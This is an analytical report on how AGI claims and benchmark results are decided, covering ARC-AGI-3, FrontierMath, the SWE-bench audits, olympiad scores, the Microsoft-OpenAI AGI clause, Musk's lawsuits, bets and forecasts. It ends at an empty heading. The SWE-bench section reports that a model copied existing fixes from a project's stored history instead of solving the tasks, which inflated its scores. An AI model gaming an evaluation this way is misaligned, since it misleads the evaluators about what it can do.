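On the day Brockman welcomed the AGI era, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

This surprised ARC Prize's researchers, who had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it solved a game. They now think that once a frontier model understands the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

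But ARC Prize said "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the benchmark, it had said that saturation wouldn't prove AGI. It does consider Astra's result meaningful progress towards systems that can generalise. According to TNW, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

That position is consistent with ARC Prize's definition, under which AGI would have to learn any skill that a person can. Games with fixed rules and a definite way to win cover only a small part of what people learn. A very low score on the games is good evidence that a system lacks something people have. A perfect score would remove that evidence, but the system could still lack other human abilities.

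The result also covers only one kind of efficiency, because ARC-AGI-3's scoring leaves out computing costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn as efficiently as a human, so whether Astra meets it even for these games depends on whether computing costs count.

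### Is each new version a harder test or a new criterion?

ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice, so critics could object that no system can ever pass if a harder version follows every success.

The strongest reply is that the definition of intelligence hasn't changed. Chollet described it as efficient learning in 2019, five years before o3, and each version of ARC-AGI was designed to measure that with new tasks. A teacher who replaces leaked exam questions is still testing the same subject, and ARC Prize had good reason to think its puzzles had been compromised in a similar way.

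The timing also counts against the complaint. Chollet predicted o3's trouble with ARC-AGI-2 before anyone could run the finished test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from January 2026, describes six months of work on interactive games, so ARC Prize had begun ARC-AGI-3 when the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 was still 24% or lower. In April, ARC Prize made the test easier by scoring models against a median player instead of the second-best of ten.

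But ARC Prize designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", which limits what a low launch score can show. Anyone who looks for tasks that current models fail will find some, and models will do badly on a test made of them. Opus 4.6's 0.50% showed a real weakness but didn't measure the model's overall distance from human intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence, but scores on tasks chosen this way are not enough to show this.

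The scores also suggest that each new test exposes a real gap in ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's list. Judged by ARC-AGI-2 alone, it would look fairly close to the leaders.

Under the condition Chollet set in 2024, the criterion is met when people run out of tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI. This gives the criterion a stopping point, but a vague one, because nobody has said how long to search or how many people should take part. The condition also applies only while the tasks remain easy for ordinary people.

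ARC-AGI-4 may not keep to that rule. ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. If untrained people can solve those tasks in a few minutes, the benchmark will be another sample of what people can learn. If they can't, the complaint about a moving criterion will be justified, because ARC Prize will be asking for something most people don't do, much like the revolutionary discoveries that Chen and colleagues thought AGI didn't require.

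## How other benchmarks came to be declared solved

ARC Prize writes its own puzzles, runs the tests and decides what to claim about the scores. Other benchmarks divide this work differently, and sometimes one company pays for the problems, enters its own model and announces the result. Who does each job affects how soon anyone finds a mistake in the test and who has to admit it, though a company's involvement doesn't make its result false.

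### FrontierMath, from 5% to 97.6%

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced Epoch AI's benchmark of the same name, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The original 300 problems came in three tiers, and in July 2025 Epoch added a fourth with 50 harder ones. Most Tier 4 contributors were professors or postdoctoral researchers who spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The best model at launch scored about 5%. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

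On FrontierMath Tier 4, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits its answer, usually a number or a formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model can get the point by guessing well or finding a shortcut. By launch, models had solved only three Tier 4 problems, and they relied on correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a later case in which GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

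Mistakes in the answer key had the opposite effect, because a model could solve a problem correctly and get no credit. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for a final total of 42%. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

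量子位 reports that OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 pick out doubtful problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. This was a sensible way to review hundreds of research-level problems, but it probably works best where a model disagrees with the answer key. If the models made the same mistake as a problem's author, nobody may have noticed.

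In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and guessed that repeated runs would never bring this above 70%. The errors in the answer key had probably caused some of that apparent limit.

The errors can't explain the rise from 5%, though. A score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three correct answers. Even if all three were among the 31 problems that Epoch later left unchanged, the best model at launch would have solved less than 10% of those. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which fits 40 correct answers out of 41, since two of the 43 remaining problems are public and don't count towards the score.

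### When Epoch called Tier 4 saturated

OpenAI claimed in its launch post for Astra on 3 September that the model "saturates" Tier 4. Epoch declared the tier saturated about a week later, after Astra solved its last problem that no AI system had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

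Epoch's statement that AI has solved every problem counts all attempts by all models together, which raises the total. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, for a total of eight. It scored 13% on each run and 17% on the two combined. Combining attempts matters less for Astra because its own score is already close to 100%.

Epoch was stricter with its next benchmark, 68 of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and requires a proof that software can check. Astra solved two, a score of 3%, and the four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets, but Epoch reports these separately and says the score is still 3%.

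The model that saturated Tier 4 failed at almost all of these Erdős problems, probably mainly because mathematicians had already found the answer to every Tier 4 problem, while nobody had solved these. The problems are also harder because the proofs must be written in a form that software can check. One AI proof of a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in checkable form. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money before finishing it in the required form.

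### OpenAI's funding and access

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had passed 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's FrontierMath paper first acknowledged OpenAI's support that same day. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the support without OpenAI's permission.

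Epoch AI later disclosed the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 original problems, and could see them and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. According to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six significant contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

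The contributors had a fair complaint whether or not the access affected any score. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's result accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on hidden problems.

Suspicion grew when OpenAI and Epoch AI published very different FrontierMath scores. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cites a case in which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests innocent reasons for such gaps: OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and it tested on 180 problems while Epoch used 290. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* also raises the concern that OpenAI could use the benchmark to guide development without training on it. A company that can test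 every experimental version on the benchmark will tend to keep the changes that raise its score.

Hidden problems help show whether a developer's special access gave its model an advantage, because access should help more on the problems the developer can see. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access helped.

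Epoch removed seven private problems in June, so at least 13 of the 20 hidden ones must have remained. If OpenAI's access hasn't changed and Astra missed only one problem, Astra solved at least 12 that OpenAI had never seen. Anthropic had no special access, yet its Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in Epoch's tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's access therefore isn't a good explanation for the saturation of Tier 4, though outsiders can tell only because Epoch withheld some problems and eventually published the terms.

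### How SWE-bench marks a repair

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source project and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair. The repair must then pass two sets of hidden tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. The other already passes on the old code and should keep passing, which shows that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

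This works only if the tests check what the report asked for. Suppose a library's booking program lets two readers reserve the same room at the same time. The report asks for a fix, and the model makes the program refuse the second booking. Three kinds of faulty test could give the wrong result:

- A test that is too narrow looks for an error message called "RoomTaken", because the original programmer chose that name. The model called its message "BookingConflict", so a good repair fails.
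- A test that is too wide also checks that the program emails the first reader. The programmer added this feature in the same update, but the report never mentioned it, and the good repair fails again.
- A test that is too loose tries only two bookings that start at the same time. A bad repair that still allows bookings from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 5 will pass.

The original SWE-bench had many faults, so engineers working for OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented the smaller set in August 2024, and companies soon quoted scores on it when they released models.

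### Two audits in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had reviewed 138 tasks that o3 didn't reliably solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers checking each one. They found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16% of the benchmark's 500. The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark could be higher than 16%, but there is no reason to expect 59.4%, because unfair tests are more likely to turn up among tasks that a strong model keeps failing.

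Choosing the tasks this way also meant that the audit could find tests that rejected good repairs but would mostly miss tests that let bad ones through, because those tasks would mostly be among the 362 that o3 usually passed. OpenAI did find that the benchmark was contaminated, which is another reason to think scores were too high. The leading models it checked could reproduce some of the original programmers' fixes from memory.

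OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected the next day. One participant in the discussion, who had audited the full set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests required a class (a named unit of code) to have the exact name the original programmer had given it. The participant had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers but received no reply.

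OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Pro in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The audit covered 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it.

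Some models had meanwhile been finding the answers in a project's stored history, which can contain the fix that a model is supposed to write. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied from this history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The programming software company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

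Opus 4.8's score would have fallen further, to about 32%, if it had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it looked up. It evidently could have solved most of them without help, but looking up the fix was quicker.

The 73.0% is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, a model could hardly score above 70% legitimately. Assuming that Cursor used the same tasks, some of the broken ones must be passable, perhaps because their tests are loose or because the model has memorized the project or guesses the names its programmers would use. The faults in SWE-bench Pro therefore push scores both up and down, so adding 30 points would not correct a score.

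OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, announced that it was no longer useful, chose SWE-bench Pro as its successor and then rejected that too. OpenAI's own models compete on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones people use. Its criticism of SWE-bench Pro is still credible because an outsider and a rival ranking company had also found serious faults.

### Gold medals at the mathematical olympiad

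The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 of the 42 points by solving five of that year's problems. This was the minimum score for a gold medal, which about one in ten contestants won. Both companies said their models had worked within the students' time limits and written their proofs in ordinary language.

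OpenAI and Google DeepMind differed in how their proofs were marked. OpenAI, which announced its result first, had three former olympiad medallists grade its proofs and accepted a mark only when all three agreed. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the olympiad's coordinators, who marked them by the same rules as the students' work. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, then confirmed the score.

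The threshold for gold was 35 points, and OpenAI's model would have dropped to silver if it had lost one more point. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking guidelines, which weren't public. This is a good objection to the word "gold", because markers with a different scheme might well disagree about one point in 42. It is a weaker objection to the mathematics, because OpenAI published its proofs and any mathematician could check them for gaps.

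Through official marking, the organisers could confirm that the proofs were correct. They said they couldn't check how much computing a company had used or whether people had helped, so only the companies could vouch for those conditions.

Companies claimed perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A perfect score is easier to refute than a score of 35 points, because one gap in one proof disproves it, and the marking must be equally strict. These claims deserve the same trust as Google DeepMind's 2025 result only if the olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs.

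### Above which humans?

The olympiad compares models with some of the world's best young mathematicians. Most benchmarks have a human baseline that is easier to beat, and there are several possible baselines to choose from.

In a made-up test of 100 disputes between landlords and tenants, each question describes a problem, such as a broken boiler or a damp wall, and the test-taker must say who has to pay. A model answers 76 correctly.

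| Human baseline | Score | Is the model, at 76%, above it? |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers paid per answer | 58% | Yes |
| A representative sample of adults, with plenty of time | 67% | Yes |
| The average of ten housing lawyers | 84% | No |
| The best of those ten lawyers | 93% | No |
| Questions that at least one of the ten got right | 99% | No |

A company could truthfully advertise that its model beats humans at housing law, and a lawyers' association could truthfully reply that the same answers fall short of every sensible standard. The useful baseline depends on the decision being made. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might want to know whether the model is better than asking a neighbour, while a law firm would compare it with its own staff.

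Taking the best score in a group also rewards luck. Suppose all ten lawyers are equally good and each has an 84% chance of answering any question correctly. On 100 questions, their scores will typically vary by about four points either way, and the highest of the ten will average about 90%. About six points of the "best human" score would then come from picking the top scorer after the test. The last row of the table favors people even more, because it gives them ten attempts at each question and the model one. Epoch's count of Tier 4 problems that any model has solved gives models the same kind of advantage.

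Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in OpenAI's early work on school arithmetic, children aged nine to 12 scored 60% on one test and the model scored 55%, which delighted the researchers. They had also written that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. A model that scored 65% would therefore have been above human level compared with the children tested, but far below it compared with the bright student.

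### How well benchmarks measure what they name

A test with a perfect answer key and a fair baseline can still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues examined the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Twenty-nine experts read the benchmark papers and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them.

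About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definition was missing or disputed. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, including defining the ability before choosing the tasks, checking for contamination, and explaining why success at the tasks is evidence of the ability.

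The missing statistics matter when results are close. The Decoder reports Claude Fable 5's Tier 4 score as 88%, and 量子位 reports it as 90.2%. With 41 problems, that is a difference of one answer. The uncertainty in either score is about five points, and a headline about a new record can easily be based on a smaller difference than that.

Bean and colleagues' findings don't mean that half of all benchmark results are wrong. A vague definition does little harm if people use a score only to choose between two models for a similar task. It does more harm when someone announces that a model can "reason" or "program" at a human level, because those words cover far more than the tasks tested. SWE-bench, for example, tests repairs to existing software but not the work of deciding what a program should do.

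The cases also differ in who checked the result and how much had to change later.

| Case | Criterion | Who made the declaration | Independent check | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | AI has solved every problem at least once | OpenAI, then Epoch AI | Epoch AI tested models on problems hidden from OpenAI, which funds the benchmark | Epoch AI had corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems three months earlier |
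| SWE-bench Verified | A repair passes both sets of hidden tests | OpenAI, which declared the benchmark no longer useful | Engineers reviewed 138 tasks, but for OpenAI | OpenAI found at least 82 of the 138 flawed and stopped using the benchmark |
| SWE-bench Pro | A repair passes the hidden tests | OpenAI, which recommended the benchmark | An outside audit judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable | OpenAI estimated that 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation |
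| OpenAI at the 2025 olympiad | 35 of 42 points | OpenAI | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI, and published proofs | None |
| Google DeepMind at the 2025 olympiad | 35 of 42 points | Google DeepMind, confirmed by the olympiad's president | The olympiad's own coordinators | None |

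## Contracts, bets and forecasts that need a ruling

A benchmark's owner can correct a wrong answer key and publish new scores. A contract or bet leaves less room for error, because money changes hands once somebody rules that a machine has reached the milestone. Its terms have to specify in advance what counts as reaching it and who decides. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to do this for AGI and apparently gave up in 2026, after almost seven years.

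### What AGI would have ended for Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through OpenAI's later statements. The contract stayed private until it became a trial exhibit in 2026. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page document defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", which is almost the same wording as in OpenAI's Charter.

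OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's explanation that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. Microsoft could have kept using the older models but would have lost any claim to the most valuable one. This was meant to keep AGI out of an investor's control, but it also meant that six people voting on a vague definition could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money.

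A later agreement reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. As Willison quotes the report, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the Charter's definition, not a replacement. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit until 2029.

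An accountant can check a company's profits, but profits depend on much more than how capable its systems are. If three companies with equally capable systems cut their prices to win customers, perhaps none of them would ever earn $100 billion, while a company with a weaker system and no competitors might. A profit test can also require judgement. If the reported wording is accurate, OpenAI only needed systems able to generate the profits, so someone would have had to estimate future earnings before any money came in.

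### The expert panel

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft also gained rights to models developed after AGI, so a declaration would no longer end its access to OpenAI's best systems. The companies changed the terms again in April 2026, and the table compares the two announcements.

| What Microsoft had | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
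|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights, including sales of model access through its Azure cloud service | Until AGI | Ended |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

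The panel could have stopped a premature declaration but not a late one, because it had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. Which was the bigger danger depends on OpenAI's incentives. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* argues that OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI as soon as possible, to regain control of its technology, and that Microsoft had an equally obvious reason to slow the process down. Microsoft was also in a strong position to ask for a panel, since OpenAI needed its consent to restructure and stood to lose up to $10 billion if the restructuring wasn't finished by the end of the year. Windows Central mentions unconfirmed claims that OpenAI had considered using a coding agent as grounds for declaring AGI early.

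Siegler thought the panel was an improvement on a board with a huge conflict of interest, but he asked who would sit on it and how its members could define AGI when nobody else could. OpenAI named no members in its announcement and did not explain what the panel would do if its members disagreed about the definition rather than the evidence.

A joint statement of 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were still unchanged. Two months later, in an announcement that doesn't mention AGI, Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder reported the same. In September, Brockman said that no contract depended on the term any longer, which supports their accounts.

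The timing affects how much weight Brockman's other remarks deserve. If OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in March 2026 and formally declared it AGI, a panel would have had to examine the claim, and Microsoft's share of the revenue would have depended on the panel's decision. By September, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without a panel having to review the claim.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

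The 2019 clause had also given outsiders a reason to claim that AGI had arrived. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in a California court in February 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asserted that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 and Q*, an OpenAI project then known only from news reports, were both AGI.

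Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school applicants, and 77% on an exam for wine waiters. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

This was weak support for the ruling Musk wanted. The researchers had called GPT-4 incomplete, and exams for lawyers and wine waiters test only part of what those jobs require. Musk claims in his complaint that GPT-4 was better than people at "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, but the contract's definition requires a system to be better at most such work. GPT-4 later scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten abilities.

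Musk's argument about the board was better. He claimed that after the old board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, Altman hand-picked new directors with Microsoft's approval, and that they would have every reason to delay a finding of AGI indefinitely. OpenAI made no declaration while the clause was in force, which fits his prediction but also the simpler explanation that no system yet met the definition. Musk had his own interest in the matter, since he had founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

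OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said people had hailed GPT-4 as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which implies that GPT-4 was not itself AGI.

No court decided the point. Musk withdrew the first suit on 11 June 2024, days before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, according to Akin Gump's *Elon Musk Drops Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2024). Euronews (2024) reported that he gave no reason and remained free to sue again. He did so in August, in federal court. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that he asked the court either to cancel Microsoft's licence or to decide whether OpenAI's newest models were AGI. The complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, named GPT-4, GPT-4T and GPT-4o.

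By the time of the trial in spring 2026, the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information, and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that their verdict covered two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and was only advisory. DW reports that the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims.

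Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that jurors found that any harm to Musk occurred before the cut-off dates for his claims, which were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after all three dates, so the jurors could reach their verdict without considering it.

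Musk complained that he had lost on a technicality and said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Even a successful appeal might not produce a ruling on AGI, because the licence that made the question matter has changed twice since he first sued, and judges generally avoid deciding more than a case requires.

### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

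A bet can avoid this problem by covering only the disputed question. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The money goes to a charity the winner chooses. They published detailed rules on Long Bets, a website for long-term predictions.

The test has three human judges, three human players and one machine. Each judge chats by text with all four contestants for two hours each, making 24 hours of conversation altogether. The judge then decides whether each contestant is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. The machine has to pass in two ways:

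- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Its median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three human players.

In this made-up result, 4 is the most human rank.

| Contestant | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Machine | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine beats Ben and Carol, so it passes on rank. It would still fail if Judges 1 and 2 had both decided it was a machine, because only one judge would then have taken it for a human.

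GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in Jones and Bergen's experiment doesn't settle the bet, because the experiment's conversations were much shorter. Interrogators had five minutes, or 15 in the replication, to question two witnesses, while a judge in the bet has two hours for each contestant. The extra time may help the judges, since those in Zhang and colleagues' study got better at spotting the machine as conversations went on.

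The verdicts also mean different things. GPT-4.5 won a game whenever the judge thought it seemed more human than the person it was paired with. A judge in the bet can call a contestant a machine even if it seemed more human than someone else, so we can't work out from GPT-4.5's win rate how many of the bet's judges would call it a machine.

Finally, Kurzweil can win the bet only through a contest held under its own rules. A three-person committee runs it, made up of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third member, and either man can send someone in his place. Jones and Bergen ran a different contest for a different purpose, so their results don't settle the bet, though they are a good reason to think Kurzweil might win.

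The longer conversations make the bet a harder test for a machine, but three judges are very few. A machine that could convince 30% of judges in two-hour conversations would convince at least two out of three about 22% of the time. If it entered three such contests with new judges, it would have a 52% chance of doing so at least once. It would also need to meet the bet's ranking requirement. A result with 300 judges would be much more convincing.

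### Metaculus's weaker question

Metaculus, the forecasting site, has two questions with written conditions for AGI, and a Turing test is only one condition in each. The easier question is when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system, rather than separate programs joined together, must meet all four conditions and be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in a game.

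| Condition | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed; GPT-4.5's result is close in spirit, but the contest hasn't run since 2019 |
| Score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas | Very probably |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, from images of the pages | Yes for the score, but the system may have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can't check |
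| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Not established |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "The jug wouldn't fit under the tap because it was too tall", "it" must be the jug. These sentences were once difficult for computers, but today's language models handle them easily.

The Atari game probably keeps the question open, along with the lack of an accepted Turing test. Specialised programs mastered Montezuma's Revenge years ago, but they couldn't sit an exam or hold a conversation. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a general system can now learn unfamiliar games quickly, but its games wait for each move, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. Developers also have little reason to test a new model on a game from 1984, so the condition could remain unmet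 simply because nobody has tried.

### Metaculus's stronger question

The other question asks about the "first general AI system" and again requires one system to meet four conditions.

| Condition | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | Not established |
| Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment | Not established |
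| Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject | Yes for the average, uncertain for every subject |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably, but developers rarely report this score now |

The model car is the hardest condition to dismiss. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and the Levels of AGI grid leave out physical work, but this question can't close without a robot that can handle small parts precisely. Forecasters' dates therefore depend partly on their expectations for robotics. The question's Turing test is also much more demanding than any Jones and Bergen ran, since a witness might have to send a photograph of its kitchen or a recording of its voice.

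The condition on MMLU has the opposite problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below 75% in that subject because the answer key is faulty. Whoever rules on the question will have to decide whether to follow the condition's wording or its purpose.

### Why a forecast can move later as AI improves

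On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a community forecast of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. Both forecasts predate Astra's release.

Such a date can move later even when every new model is better than the last, because each day without a pass rules out part of the forecast. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gave each year from 2025 to 2028 a 20% chance of being the year of the first pass, leaving 20% for later years. Her median date was the middle of 2027. By the end of 2026 no system has passed, which rules out the 40% she gave to the first two years. If she keeps the same relative chances for the remaining years, her median moves to the middle of 2028. She hasn't become more pessimistic about AI, and she might have expected the progress that took place.

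Forecasts also change as forecasters learn the question's conditions. Someone who has read only the headline about "AGI" may choose an early date, then a later one after reading about the model car condition. A forecaster who learns that nobody plans to hold the required Turing test should also choose a later date, however human the newest models seem. The community date therefore combines beliefs about AI with beliefs about whether anyone will run the tests.

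### Asking a panel instead

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asks when a majority of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than using a fixed test. Under its definition, a system has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

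Without the assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%), so agreement becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

The 2032 and 2050 estimates are for different events. The institute's condition is easier to meet than Metaculus's in one respect, because it doesn't require a robot to build anything. But it is much harder in another, because a system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could pass all four of Metaculus's tests and still be a worse tax adviser than a good human one. Some of the 18-year difference must come from these definitions, though nobody can say how much without asking both groups the same question.

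Unlike a list of tests written years in advance, the institute's question lets experts respond to evidence that nobody foresaw, such as a system running a hospital's finances for a year. The drawback is that each expert is partly forecasting other experts' opinions. They might agree late because the word AGI embarrasses them, or early because everyone around them has started using it.

### How each kind of ruling can fail

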